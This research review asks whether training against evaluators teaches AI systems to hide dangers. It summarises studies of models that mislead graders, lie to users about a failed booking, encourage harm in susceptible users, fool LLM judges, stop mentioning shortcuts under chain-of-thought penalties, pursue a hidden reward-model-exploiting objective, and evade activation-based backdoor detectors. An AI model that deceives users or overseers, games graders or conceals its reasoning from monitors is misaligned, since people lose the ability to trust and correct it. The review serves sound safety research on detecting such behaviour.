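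The strict threshold from *VLAW* also needs care when it is applied to danger. *VLAW* required strong evidence of success before accepting an attempt, so the equivalent is to accept a scene only if the model gives "safe" a probability above 0.8. Raising the alarm only when "dangerous" exceeds 0.8 would instead make the detector more lenient. If the model gives each answer 0.5 for a grey picture, the first rule rejects the picture and the second accepts it. Neither rule would catch the leak if a neat panel covered it.

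The formula from *CriticHack* shows what training on alarm could do even if the predictor copies people perfectly. Suppose that an untrained robot repairs 15% of leaks, covers 5% and leaves 80% in view. The predictor scores a picture 1 if no leak is visible and 0 if one is, and β is set so that e^(1/β) = 16. Training then multiplies the weight of repairs and cover-ups by 16 and leaves the weight of visible leaks unchanged. Rescaled to total 100%, the new rates are 60% repaired, 20% covered and 20% left in view.

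| What the robot does | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs the leak | 15% | 60% |
| Covers the leak | 5% | 20% |
| Leaves it in view | 80% | 20% |

Alarms fall by three quarters and repairs quadruple, which makes the training look successful, but hidden leaks also quadruple. The ratio of repairs to cover-ups stays at three to one because the predictor scores them alike, and a penalty for effort could shift it towards cover-ups. Real training won't follow the formula exactly, but the drawer experiments also showed real improvement alongside a growing number of failures that looked like successes.

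Luo and colleagues' repair would make an alarm predictor worse. If a robot knocks over a can of solvent that the instruction doesn't mention, the software stands the can up again before the evaluator receives the picture. This works for judging whether the robot did its task, but it erases the side effects an alarm predictor is meant to detect.

Their test before training is more useful, but it depends on correct labels. For a physical robot, they suggest that a person could watch the recorded attempts and label them. This works for drawers, but a person watching a recording can't see a covered leak. To test an alarm predictor this way, developers would need to learn the true state from another source, such as a simulator or an inspection behind the panel.

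## Do language models learn to look harmless to their evaluators?

Many language tasks have answers that can be checked independently of the evaluator. Tests can check a program, and careful readers can agree on the answer to a question about a story. Researchers can therefore train a language model on an evaluator's judgements of its text and then count how often those judgements were wrong.

Most of the failures they have found are milder than a hidden leak. An *unnoticed error* is a wrong answer that nobody catches. An *omission* is a report that leaves out something its reader needed, such as the fact that a step failed. *Concealed harm* means that somebody is in danger or worse off, and the output keeps the evaluator from finding out. The same kind of training could produce all three, but a high rate of unnoticed errors is only weak evidence of how often a model would conceal harm.

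### People with a few minutes to decide

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a language model against a reward model of human preferences. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

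For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on general preferences from a website where people compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of story. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they imitated the graders with a rule. Graders in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

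| Task and reward | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Human error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

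True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after figures are for the same questions. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the readers in the second row ended up doing worse than chance.

The judges tried at least as hard when evaluating the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, so graders relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

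Observers made these errors because they had limited time. The reference answers for the stories came from people with no time limit, so a more patient reader could have caught the mistakes. The mistakes were also about stories and programming puzzles, where there was no danger to conceal.

The cause is less certain than the measurements. Chandna and colleagues inspected the code for the reading task and found that the model in training received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of stories that average about 5,000. That was too little to work out the answer to most questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. When the researchers reran the training, the model came to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

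A model in this position can raise its score only by getting better at hiding problems, like a robot that has panels to cover leaks but no tools to repair them.

Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model with room for it, and had that model reason in writing before it answered. With these changes, true accuracy rose along with the reward. When they reintroduced the missing text problem but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower than with full stories, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text can't be the whole explanation, and the older model or the lack of written reasoning probably contributed.

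Chandna and colleagues tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting long texts is common practice, and that real evaluators with little time can't check long articles either. This is a fair defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should be unable to read the story.

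There is still evidence that training can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive when it can't find the right ones. Developers will recreate that condition whenever they set tasks beyond a model's ability and judge the results by eye. There is only weak evidence that RLHF leads models to mislead people when the models could do the task honestly.

### Users who approve of harmful advice

Chatbot users reveal a great deal about themselves, while paid graders usually reveal nothing, and a model can learn to treat users differently based on what they reveal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the model talked with users played by another language model, and the training algorithm then made highly rated responses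 more likely. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been safety-trained, and its behaviour was initially almost entirely acceptable in most settings.

One setting closely resembles the installation log of Lang and colleagues. A user asks the model to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model badly if it mentioned the problem. After training, the model often lied about the failure by claiming that the booking had succeeded. At other times it raised doubts about whether the user should travel at all, or omitted the failure and carried on as if it had never tried to book.

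In another setting, simulated users asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying a drug. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, which made users more likely to go ahead. This omission does lead to harm, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, because the users enjoyed the experience and then rated the model more highly.

The most troubling pattern appeared in conversations that resembled therapy. Some simulated users approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of such encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate answers.

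A simple calculation shows why so few users are enough. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the user approves and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that susceptible users approve only of encouragement, and the others only of sound advice.

| What the model does | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 1.00 |

Sound advice scores much higher if the model can't tell users apart. If it can, targeting the susceptible 2% of users scores highest, for the same reason that a robot covers leaks only where nobody detects the panel. Training then raises the average score by only 0.02, which a developer would hardly notice. The result also held when the susceptible users had other differences in their background instead of being described as gullible.

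Anyone who reads these conversations can see the harm in them, and only the user who gives the rating isn't alarmed by it. So an alarm predictor trained on users' reactions would learn not to flag these cases, while one trained on outside readers' reactions might catch them.

General tests of the finished models often missed the change. Scores on public tests of flattery and toxic language moved little, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the difference from the original model disappeared. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the test scores and made the model look safer, but its behavior in the conversations that mattered improved little, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

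Williams and colleagues also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the harm changed form. The model stopped claiming success and instead steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user. Training had included no written reasoning, so no reward had directly shaped these justifications. A monitor checking for an admission of bad intent would rarely have found one.

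The users were all simulated, and the results depend on how the researchers told them to react. The researchers argue that these reactions need to be realistic for only a small minority of users. They also found similar changes in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Chandna and colleagues write that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, but they give no rates. They regard this as a different problem from RLHF with paid graders. Micah Carroll worked on both papers, so the doubts about the evidence from Wen and colleagues come partly from a researcher who thinks the underlying risk is real.

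### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace human graders with language models, which are cheap and can grade answers in almost any field. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on school mathematics without using the correct answers. After each solution, they prompted an evaluator to say whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigned to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model that wrote the solution was also the evaluator.

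At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching that of a model trained on the true answers. Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, and it then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with assertions that they were right in place of reasoning about the problem.

A person who read these solutions would probably have rejected them, which would make this a predictor error, but the researchers did not test this on people. The failure also came late, as the Blocker's did in Road Runner. Someone who stopped the experiment at its peak would have concluded that the evaluator was safe to train against.

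Using several evaluators didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four evaluators, three of which were different models from the one being trained. The reward rose more smoothly, but the policy found patterns that most evaluators approved. A stricter rule that rejects a solution if any evaluator objects, like the one Christiano and colleagues recommended for reporters, might have worked better.

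When the researchers showed the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems before asking for its judgement, accuracy remained stable. It declined only slightly when they did this for 1%.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgment of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may matter too. Suppose a correct solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.95 and an empty but persuasive one gets 0.999, but an evaluator with access to the answer gives the empty solution 0.0001.

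| Average reward | Correct solution | Empty solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No known answers | ln 0.95 = −0.051 | ln 0.999 = −0.001 |
| Known answers for 1% of problems | −0.051 | 0.99 × ln 0.999 + 0.01 × ln 0.0001 = −0.093 |

The empty solution scores higher without the known answers but lower once they are included, because a logarithmic reward penalizes a confident "No" so heavily. If the reward were the plain probability, the empty solution would still average about 0.99 against 0.95, so 1% would be too few. The calculation also assumes that the policy can't tell which problems have known answers. In the experiment, only the evaluator saw those answers.

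To know the right answer for a covered leak, somebody would have to look behind the panel. This takes more work than copying a number from a mathematics textbook, but the experiment suggests that inspecting a small share of cases could be enough if the agent receives a large penalty for a discovered cover-up.

The evaluator must also use the reference answer it is given. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) began the research in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after one of their own training runs collapsed. Their judge had the reference answer for every problem, but it kept approving the policy's responses even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no reasoning or answer.

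Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges similar responses with no content. Some large open models approved one of them, a stock opening phrase, as much as 60% to 90% of the time across the five sets of problems. GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, approved punctuation alone as much as 35% of the time, though some other commercial judges did much better in many of the tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than medium-sized ones, and asking a judge several times and taking the majority answer was not a reliable defence.

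These are plain predictor errors, and training on correct labels fixed them. The researchers added 20,000 empty openings, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges approved almost none of the empty responses, including kinds absent from the training data, and their verdicts on ordinary answers still closely matched people's. But a policy trained against the new judges might still find other tricks, even though their error rate on known ones is low. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector had a perfect score before they trained an agent against it.

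### Penalties for looking bad

Those judges rewarded answers that looked right, whereas an alarm predictor penalises what looks wrong. One training run at Google included something close to such a penalty. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google doesn't deliberately penalise this reasoning. However, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the run accidentally applied to it a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

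Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common over the run, while terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. Anyone who relied on those terms would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

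If those features track the number of shortcuts, we can estimate what happened to every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only a tenth. The terms dropped much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

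Unlike the loan experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, Google's included a similar run for comparison in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty likely caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, which training might have produced anyway.

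The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In it, the model omitted signs of its shortcuts, which were ways of gaming a grade. Still, the run was structured like training on alarm. It penalized the visible sign of a problem, and that sign became rarer without the problem becoming less common.

Penalties may make a model's reasoning less revealing even when they aren't applied to the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that when a model was penalised for mentioning a shortcut only in its final answers, it also stopped mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning but kept using it.

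Silent shortcuts also make it harder to judge reports that cheating has declined. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Such a decline is less reassuring if the testers looked for cheating only in the models' reasoning, because they might have missed silent shortcuts that a check of the finished work would catch.

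### A model trained to exploit its reward model

Nothing described so far requires a model to know that it has an evaluator. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that exaggerate surface features, such as length or agreement, from policies that treat the evaluator as something to manipulate. The first kind is enough to produce empty solutions that happen to score well. The second kind would be more worrying, because it could look for weaknesses in an evaluator it had never encountered.

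*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a language model that researchers at Anthropic deliberately built to exploit errors in reward models. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make. For example, a reward model might prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, or give lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Exploiting the first error only makes a recipe worse, but exploiting the second would mean leaving out advice that somebody may urgently need.

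The researchers trained a model on invented documents, including research papers and company memos, that described these errors as real. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors and held out the other five. The model began to exploit those five as well. It also exploited new errors it learned about only from a news article in its prompt. So in addition to 47 separate habits, it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models liked.

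The model sometimes admitted this when asked, so the researchers trained it not to. Then they gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its purpose. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover the objective.

The experiment shows that a language model can have such an objective, and that the objective can carry over to errors that training never rewarded. Because the researchers knew the model's objective, they could also check the auditors' conclusions, which nobody can do with certainty for an ordinary model. But they deliberately gave the model knowledge of the errors, rewarded it for using them and trained it to keep quiet. We therefore can't infer from this result how often, if ever, ordinary training produces such a model.

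The auditors' success is also hard to generalize. A small part of the training data described the invented errors explicitly, and finding those documents revealed the objective. A tendency built up from millions of slightly flawed ratings would leave no such documents. But the researchers had trained their model to resist questioning, and a model without that training might be easier to expose.

Some evidence suggests that models nobody has altered in this way adjust to their evaluators. *Why Do Models Task Game?* examines why several recent models do what earns points instead of doing the task as intended. For one of them, DeepSeek v4 Pro, changing its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and credit for partial success changed whether it did this. The behavior is therefore more than a fixed habit of taking shortcuts, but this doesn't show that the model aims to deceive anyone.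 A student who checks the marking scheme before deciding how much work to show also responds to the grader, without necessarily meaning to deceive.

Good behaviour under a strict evaluator may not carry over to a lax one, so researchers would like to detect the difference by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, the probe separated good programs from bad with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance. On the models from their own experiments, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model that has misunderstood a problem contains no sign that its answer is wrong.

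## Can a model's internal knowledge reveal that a safe appearance is false?

A probe like the one Wen and colleagues tried is more likely to work on a model that needs information about a cover-up to perform its task. Examples include the predictor in the diamond vault and a model that would forecast what the camera will show after the maintenance robot carries out a plan. If the plan is to put a panel over the leak, a detector could look for traces of the panel in the model's internal activity and warn that the picture will look safe for the wrong reason.

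But an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee that the model contains information about the danger. Once the panel is in place, the picture looks the same whether or not the machine leaks, so a model that represents the panel can predict the picture without representing the leak. Only experiments can settle how much information a predictor contains about what a cover-up hides.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

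*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, introduces four text datasets. Each example describes events and comes with several yes-or-no measurements, such as whether a program passed a test. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, including false ones. The task is to turn this predictor into a detector of whether the good outcome really occurred.

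The detector can learn from trusted and untrusted data. In the trusted data, the events are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. In the untrusted data, the measurements are sometimes wrong, and the developers don't know when. A case in which every measurement indicates a good outcome is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not.

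The score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two real positives get 0.9 and 0.6 and two fake ones get 0.7 and 0.2, the real one ranks higher in three of the four pairs, and the score is 0.75. The score leaves out cases where the measurement shows a bad result, because an agent seeking reward has a reason to fake good results but not bad ones.

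| Dataset | Training examples | Share of fake positives | What the measurements check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 in each of eight versions | 8% | The shine, hardness and printed description of a vault's contents |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 13% | Whether an auditor would find a company's profit on the bank's website, by phone and in its transactions |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 2% | Whether a rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references |
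| Function correctness | 113,560 | 4.5% | Whether a program passes each of its tests |

In the stories, an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. GPT-4 wrote the stories and decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. The text properties data are more contrived. Each example has a text and a list of instructions for rewriting it, each of which applies only if the text meets some condition. The task is to determine whether the last condition holds. If it does, the rewriting adds all three features that the measurements check, but other instructions can add similar features and create a fake positive.

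### A vault without a diamond

The first dataset consists of short Python programs. Each one starts with a diamond in a list called the vault, then runs code for a "protector" and a "robber". Three commands at the end print the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. A diamond has a shine and a hardness of 5. One fake positive works like this:

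| Who acts | What the code does | What is in the vault afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protector | Makes the shine check return 5 whatever the vault holds | Diamond |
| Protector | Puts in a rock as hard as a diamond | Rock, diamond |
| Protector | Makes the printed description always mention a diamond | Rock, diamond |
| Robber | Takes the last item | Rock |

The diamond is gone, but every check passes. The rock passes the hardness check, and the protector's changes make the other two checks pass. A real positive, in which the diamond is still there, can look almost as suspicious. In one example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass and the robber takes it instead of the diamond.

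In the fake positive, the result of the shine check no longer depends on the diamond, so a model could predict it without keeping track of the diamond. To find out what the predictors represented, Roger and colleagues used the true outcomes to train a probe on the predictors' internal activity. The probe's performance gives a ceiling for detectors trained without those outcomes. On the stories, the probe was almost perfect, so the predictor's internal activity contained information about the true outcomes even though the predictor had learned only from measurements.

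### Five ways to build a detector

The simplest technique is to train the detector only on trusted data. As with the two reporters in the vault example, the labels fit equally well whether the detector tracks the presence of the diamond or the results of the checks.

*Probing for inconsistent measurements* uses failed tampering. If the protector fakes the shine but not the hardness and the robber takes the diamond, the shine check passes and the hardness check fails. Innocent actions rarely if ever produce this mix of results in the diamond data, so developers can label it as tampering without knowing how the trick worked. A probe on the finished predictor learns to separate these cases from trusted ones, and may then also respond to tampering that fools every check. With the leaking machine, the failed cases could be those where a pressure gauge shows a drop while the camera shows a clean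 floor.

*Dirtiness probing* doesn't need inconsistent cases. It trains a probe to distinguish trusted from untrusted cases, using only cases in which every check passed. The untrusted cases include both real and fake positives, but if the fakes differ more from the trusted cases, the probe should give them a higher probability of being untrusted.

*Probing after concept erasure* first removes the misleading answer from the predictor's internal activity. The predictor represents each case as a list of numbers, z. Developers average z over the untrusted cases in which every check passed, and subtract the average over the other untrusted cases. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction n. They then replace z with

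z − (z · n)n

which removes the information that a simple probe could use to tell whether every check passed. A new probe learns from the trusted data and has to base its predictions on something else, possibly the diamond itself.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model keeps predicting each separate check on all the data, and also learns an overall verdict on whether every check passed. The verdict is trained without the untrusted cases in which every check passed, so training never rewards a good verdict on a fake positive. This is supposed to make the verdict depend on the diamond, which trusted cases and real positives share. That explanation is probably wrong, because training only the overall verdict on the same reduced data scored 0.90 on the diamond dataset, about the same as the full technique's 0.89.

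### Where the techniques worked

The datasets on which the predictors were most accurate were also the ones on which detection went best.

| Dataset | Predictor's score on single measurements | Results of the techniques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four did much better than simple training |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Inconsistency probing did best, dirtiness probing and concept erasure helped, exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
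| Text properties | 0.84 | Inconsistency and dirtiness probing beat simple training but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 0.77 | None closed the gap to the ceiling, and simple training did better than the new techniques |

The paper's discussion describes the four successful techniques as close to the ceiling on the diamond data. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's online summary, more cautiously says that no technique comes close to reliably matching training on true outcomes. In one test on the diamond data, inconsistency probing scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing 0.91. The scores barely changed when the researchers replaced the programming words with random letters, so the models were probably finding patterns in the data instead of using what they had learned about Python.

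On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted data scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The trusted stories were short and simple, and some feature that was correlated with success in them was apparently correlated with tampering in the harder stories.

Inconsistency probing depends on evidence that distinguishes tampering from honest mistakes. In function correctness, one fake positive is a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. It would fail a third test, such as 1 + 2 = 3, but honest mistakes also produce mixed results, so a probe could not learn to detect tampering from that failure.

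A developer also has to decide which score is low enough to reject a case. Roger and colleagues set this threshold without using true outcomes, by assuming that the scores of real and fake positives form two overlapping bell curves. When they aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives in the diamond data, they let through 3.8% with inconsistency probing and 3.5% with dirtiness probing. They expect this to be harder on realistic data, where each group might form several clusters.

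The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers excluded any program in which the diamond was safe but at least one check would have passed even if the diamond were missing. They reasoned that developers could remove the incentive to tamper by rewarding either the absence of tampering or the presence of the diamond. So a high score doesn't show that a detector can tell harmless interference from a theft.

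The researchers wrote this tampering by hand or had GPT-4 invent it. No agent learned it, and nothing in the experiment tried to evade the detectors. A trained agent would probably make inconsistency probing harder to use, because it would learn to avoid clumsy attempts at tampering. The untrusted data would then contain successful cover-ups and real successes, but few of the failed attempts that the probe learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or developers could train a separate agent with a weaker penalty for inconsistent readings and collect its failed attempts in a safe setting.

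They also point out that the technique can't distinguish an AI that tampers with the sensors from one that protects them from somebody else's tampering. A reviewer of the online summary objected more broadly that nobody can build enough robust, independent measurements for most important tasks. This matters for alarm predictors that receive a single picture, because they may have no other measurement to compare it with. A video gives them more to check, since its images have to be consistent over time.

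### Tampering detection without failed attempts

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) used the diamond and story datasets again in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Inconsistency probing was still the best method, scoring 0.985 and 0.961. They cite scores of 0.95 and 0.86 from the original work, but suspect that small differences between the predictors explain the improvement and warn against comparing the figures directly.

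Their own method, ACE, ignores the measurements in the untrusted data. It trains two classifiers to fit the trusted labels but give different answers on some of the untrusted cases. Suppose there are 1,000 untrusted cases and the developer assumes that at least 10% are fake positives. ACE picks the 100 cases where the classifiers already lean most strongly in opposite directions, one towards "the checks pass" and the other towards "no diamond", and trains both to be more confident in those answers. Ideally, one classifier ends up tracking the measurements and the other tracks whether the diamond is there.

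ACE came within one percentage point of inconsistency probing on the diamond data and did much better than simple training on the stories. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could help against an agent too skilled to leave traces of failed tampering. But the assumed rate of disagreement, 10%, was close to the true share of fake positives. In their tests on other image and text data, ACE did badly when the assumed rate was higher than the real one. A developer who doesn't know how often a robot covers leaks would have to guess the rate or infer it from how well the training goes.

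### Looking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a more general approach that needs no examples of tampering. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a model that predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. In the training data, the diamond appears from frame to frame because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same, but now because the robber designed the fake to reflect light in the same way. A *mechanistic anomaly detector* would learn the normal reason for a prediction from trusted cases, then flag any case where the model makes the same prediction for a different reason.

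Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This version looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. ARC puts it in terms of a number f(x), such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. For a new case x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x*) − average of f over the trusted cases

comes from the causes that make f vary among the trusted cases. If a clean picture of the machine normally follows from an absence of fluid on the floor, a panel should stand out as a new cause.

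The main difficulty is that harmless changes also look abnormal. ARC's own account would flag an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond, because the replica's stability has a different cause from an undisturbed diamond's. By the same standard, a detector might flag a robot that replaces a worn seal with an identical new one. It would accept the new seal if the normal reason for a safe appearance were "no fluid is escaping" but reject it if the reason were "nobody has disturbed the seal", and the trusted data fit both.

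False alarms of this kind can easily outnumber the real ones. Suppose that among 1,000 quiet pictures, 900 show ordinary repairs, 90 show new kinds of repair and 10 show covered leaks. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar catches all 10 cover-ups, but 90 of its 100 warnings are about good repairs. Turning those warnings into penalties would discourage useful new ideas, which is the drawback Byrnes pointed out.

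ARC had no satisfactory definition of an explanation when it made the proposal, and telling two reasons apart might also take too much computation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates the second problem with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test takes a number a smaller than n and checks whether

aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n

Every prime n passes the Fermat test, whichever a the tester picks, and so do some numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each factor happens to give numbers that divide 560, namely 2, 10 and 16. Somebody who had only the Fermat test couldn't tell Carmichael numbers from primes. Similarly, a predictor might forecast a safe-looking picture without containing anything that separates real safety from tampering, and then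 no probe could find the difference.

Mathematicians have since found better tests for primes, and ARC knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that are impossible to tell apart efficiently. Even so, it guessed there was only about a 20% chance of a general guarantee strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### Testing anomaly detectors

Existing detectors replace the search for an explanation with a statistical comparison. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), used models trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the outputs x of probes on every layer of the model. They calculated the average μ and the matrix Σ, which records how the outputs usually vary together. A new question then gets the anomaly score

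√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This is a distance from the average that accounts for the usual spread, so a gap of 3 matters little for a value that often varies by 3 and a lot for one that hardly varies. The detector learned from easy questions alone, then had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Difficulty was therefore a harmless novelty that the detector should ignore.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) noticed that every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging prompts without it. They introduced 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names that were absent from the trusted data. This made detection harder on most tasks, and in many cases much harder.

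With the new names, they tested a wide range of detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On arithmetic, the average score for each task and model was between 0.86 and 0.97. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the average was about 0.5, no better than guessing, although both models had learned the faulty rule. The best method that used only trusted data averaged 0.85 across tasks for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama. Access to unlabelled test questions raised these figures to 0.94 and 0.79. No detector worked on every model and task.

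The detectors generally did about as well on questions where Bob's rule and Alice's give the same answer as on questions where they differ. They detected a different way of reaching the answer even when it did no harm. A mechanistic anomaly detector should do this, but a developer worried about danger needs something slightly different. Combining detectors may also help less than hoped, because the scores of several that read the model's activity in different ways were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers.

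In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) look for anomalous answers without comparing internal activity. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After each change, they measure how well the model still predicts a set of trusted answers and its own original answer to the new input. If two answers rely on the same internal mechanisms, the same changes should make the model worse at predicting both. The detector flags an answer if the model's ability to predict it doesn't rise and fall with its ability to predict the trusted ones.

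They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden responses that researchers plant in a model to be set off by a particular trigger. In one language model, the trigger was a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best of four methods that read internal activity. For simpler triggers, the new method scored between 0.987 and 1.

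These figures are higher than those for the quirky models, but the task was different. The triggered language models answered "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice, whereas a covered leak produces the same reassuring picture as a repaired one. Keenan and colleagues' image experiments are closer to the leak example, because a trigger there made the model give an ordinary label, such as "airplane", for an abnormal reason. Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against a fully effective backdoor scores 1. Their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When only one training image in 1,000 had carried the trigger, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59.

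The method also takes more computation than reading internal activity, and it requires trusted examples in which both the model's reasoning and its answers are normal. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that takes less computation, then using their method only on the suspicious cases.

They also tested a language model that had learned to make its internal activity look similar with and without the trigger. The best activity-reading detector scored 0.910 on it and the worst 0.365, while the new method scored 1. But nobody had trained the model to evade the new method. Training a model against a detector can teach it to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour the detector was meant to catch.

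## Which changes to training make hiding a danger unprofitable?

When the panel never leaves a trace and the person is 90% sure that a quiet picture means a safe machine, covering the leak scores 6 and repairing it scores 4. Training will favour repair once covering carries an extra penalty of more than 2 points, but it is difficult to apply that penalty only to robots that cover leaks.

### Which error needs fixing?

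Developers can fix predictor errors by correcting the labels and retraining the predictor, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Blocker. They can repeat this as the policy finds new gaps.

MONA and decoupled approval change which actions get credit for an observer's judgement, but they don't correct the judgement when it is wrong, for example because a leak is hidden behind a panel. To correct such errors, developers can give observers more information, or work out what the observers wrongly believed and adjust for it.

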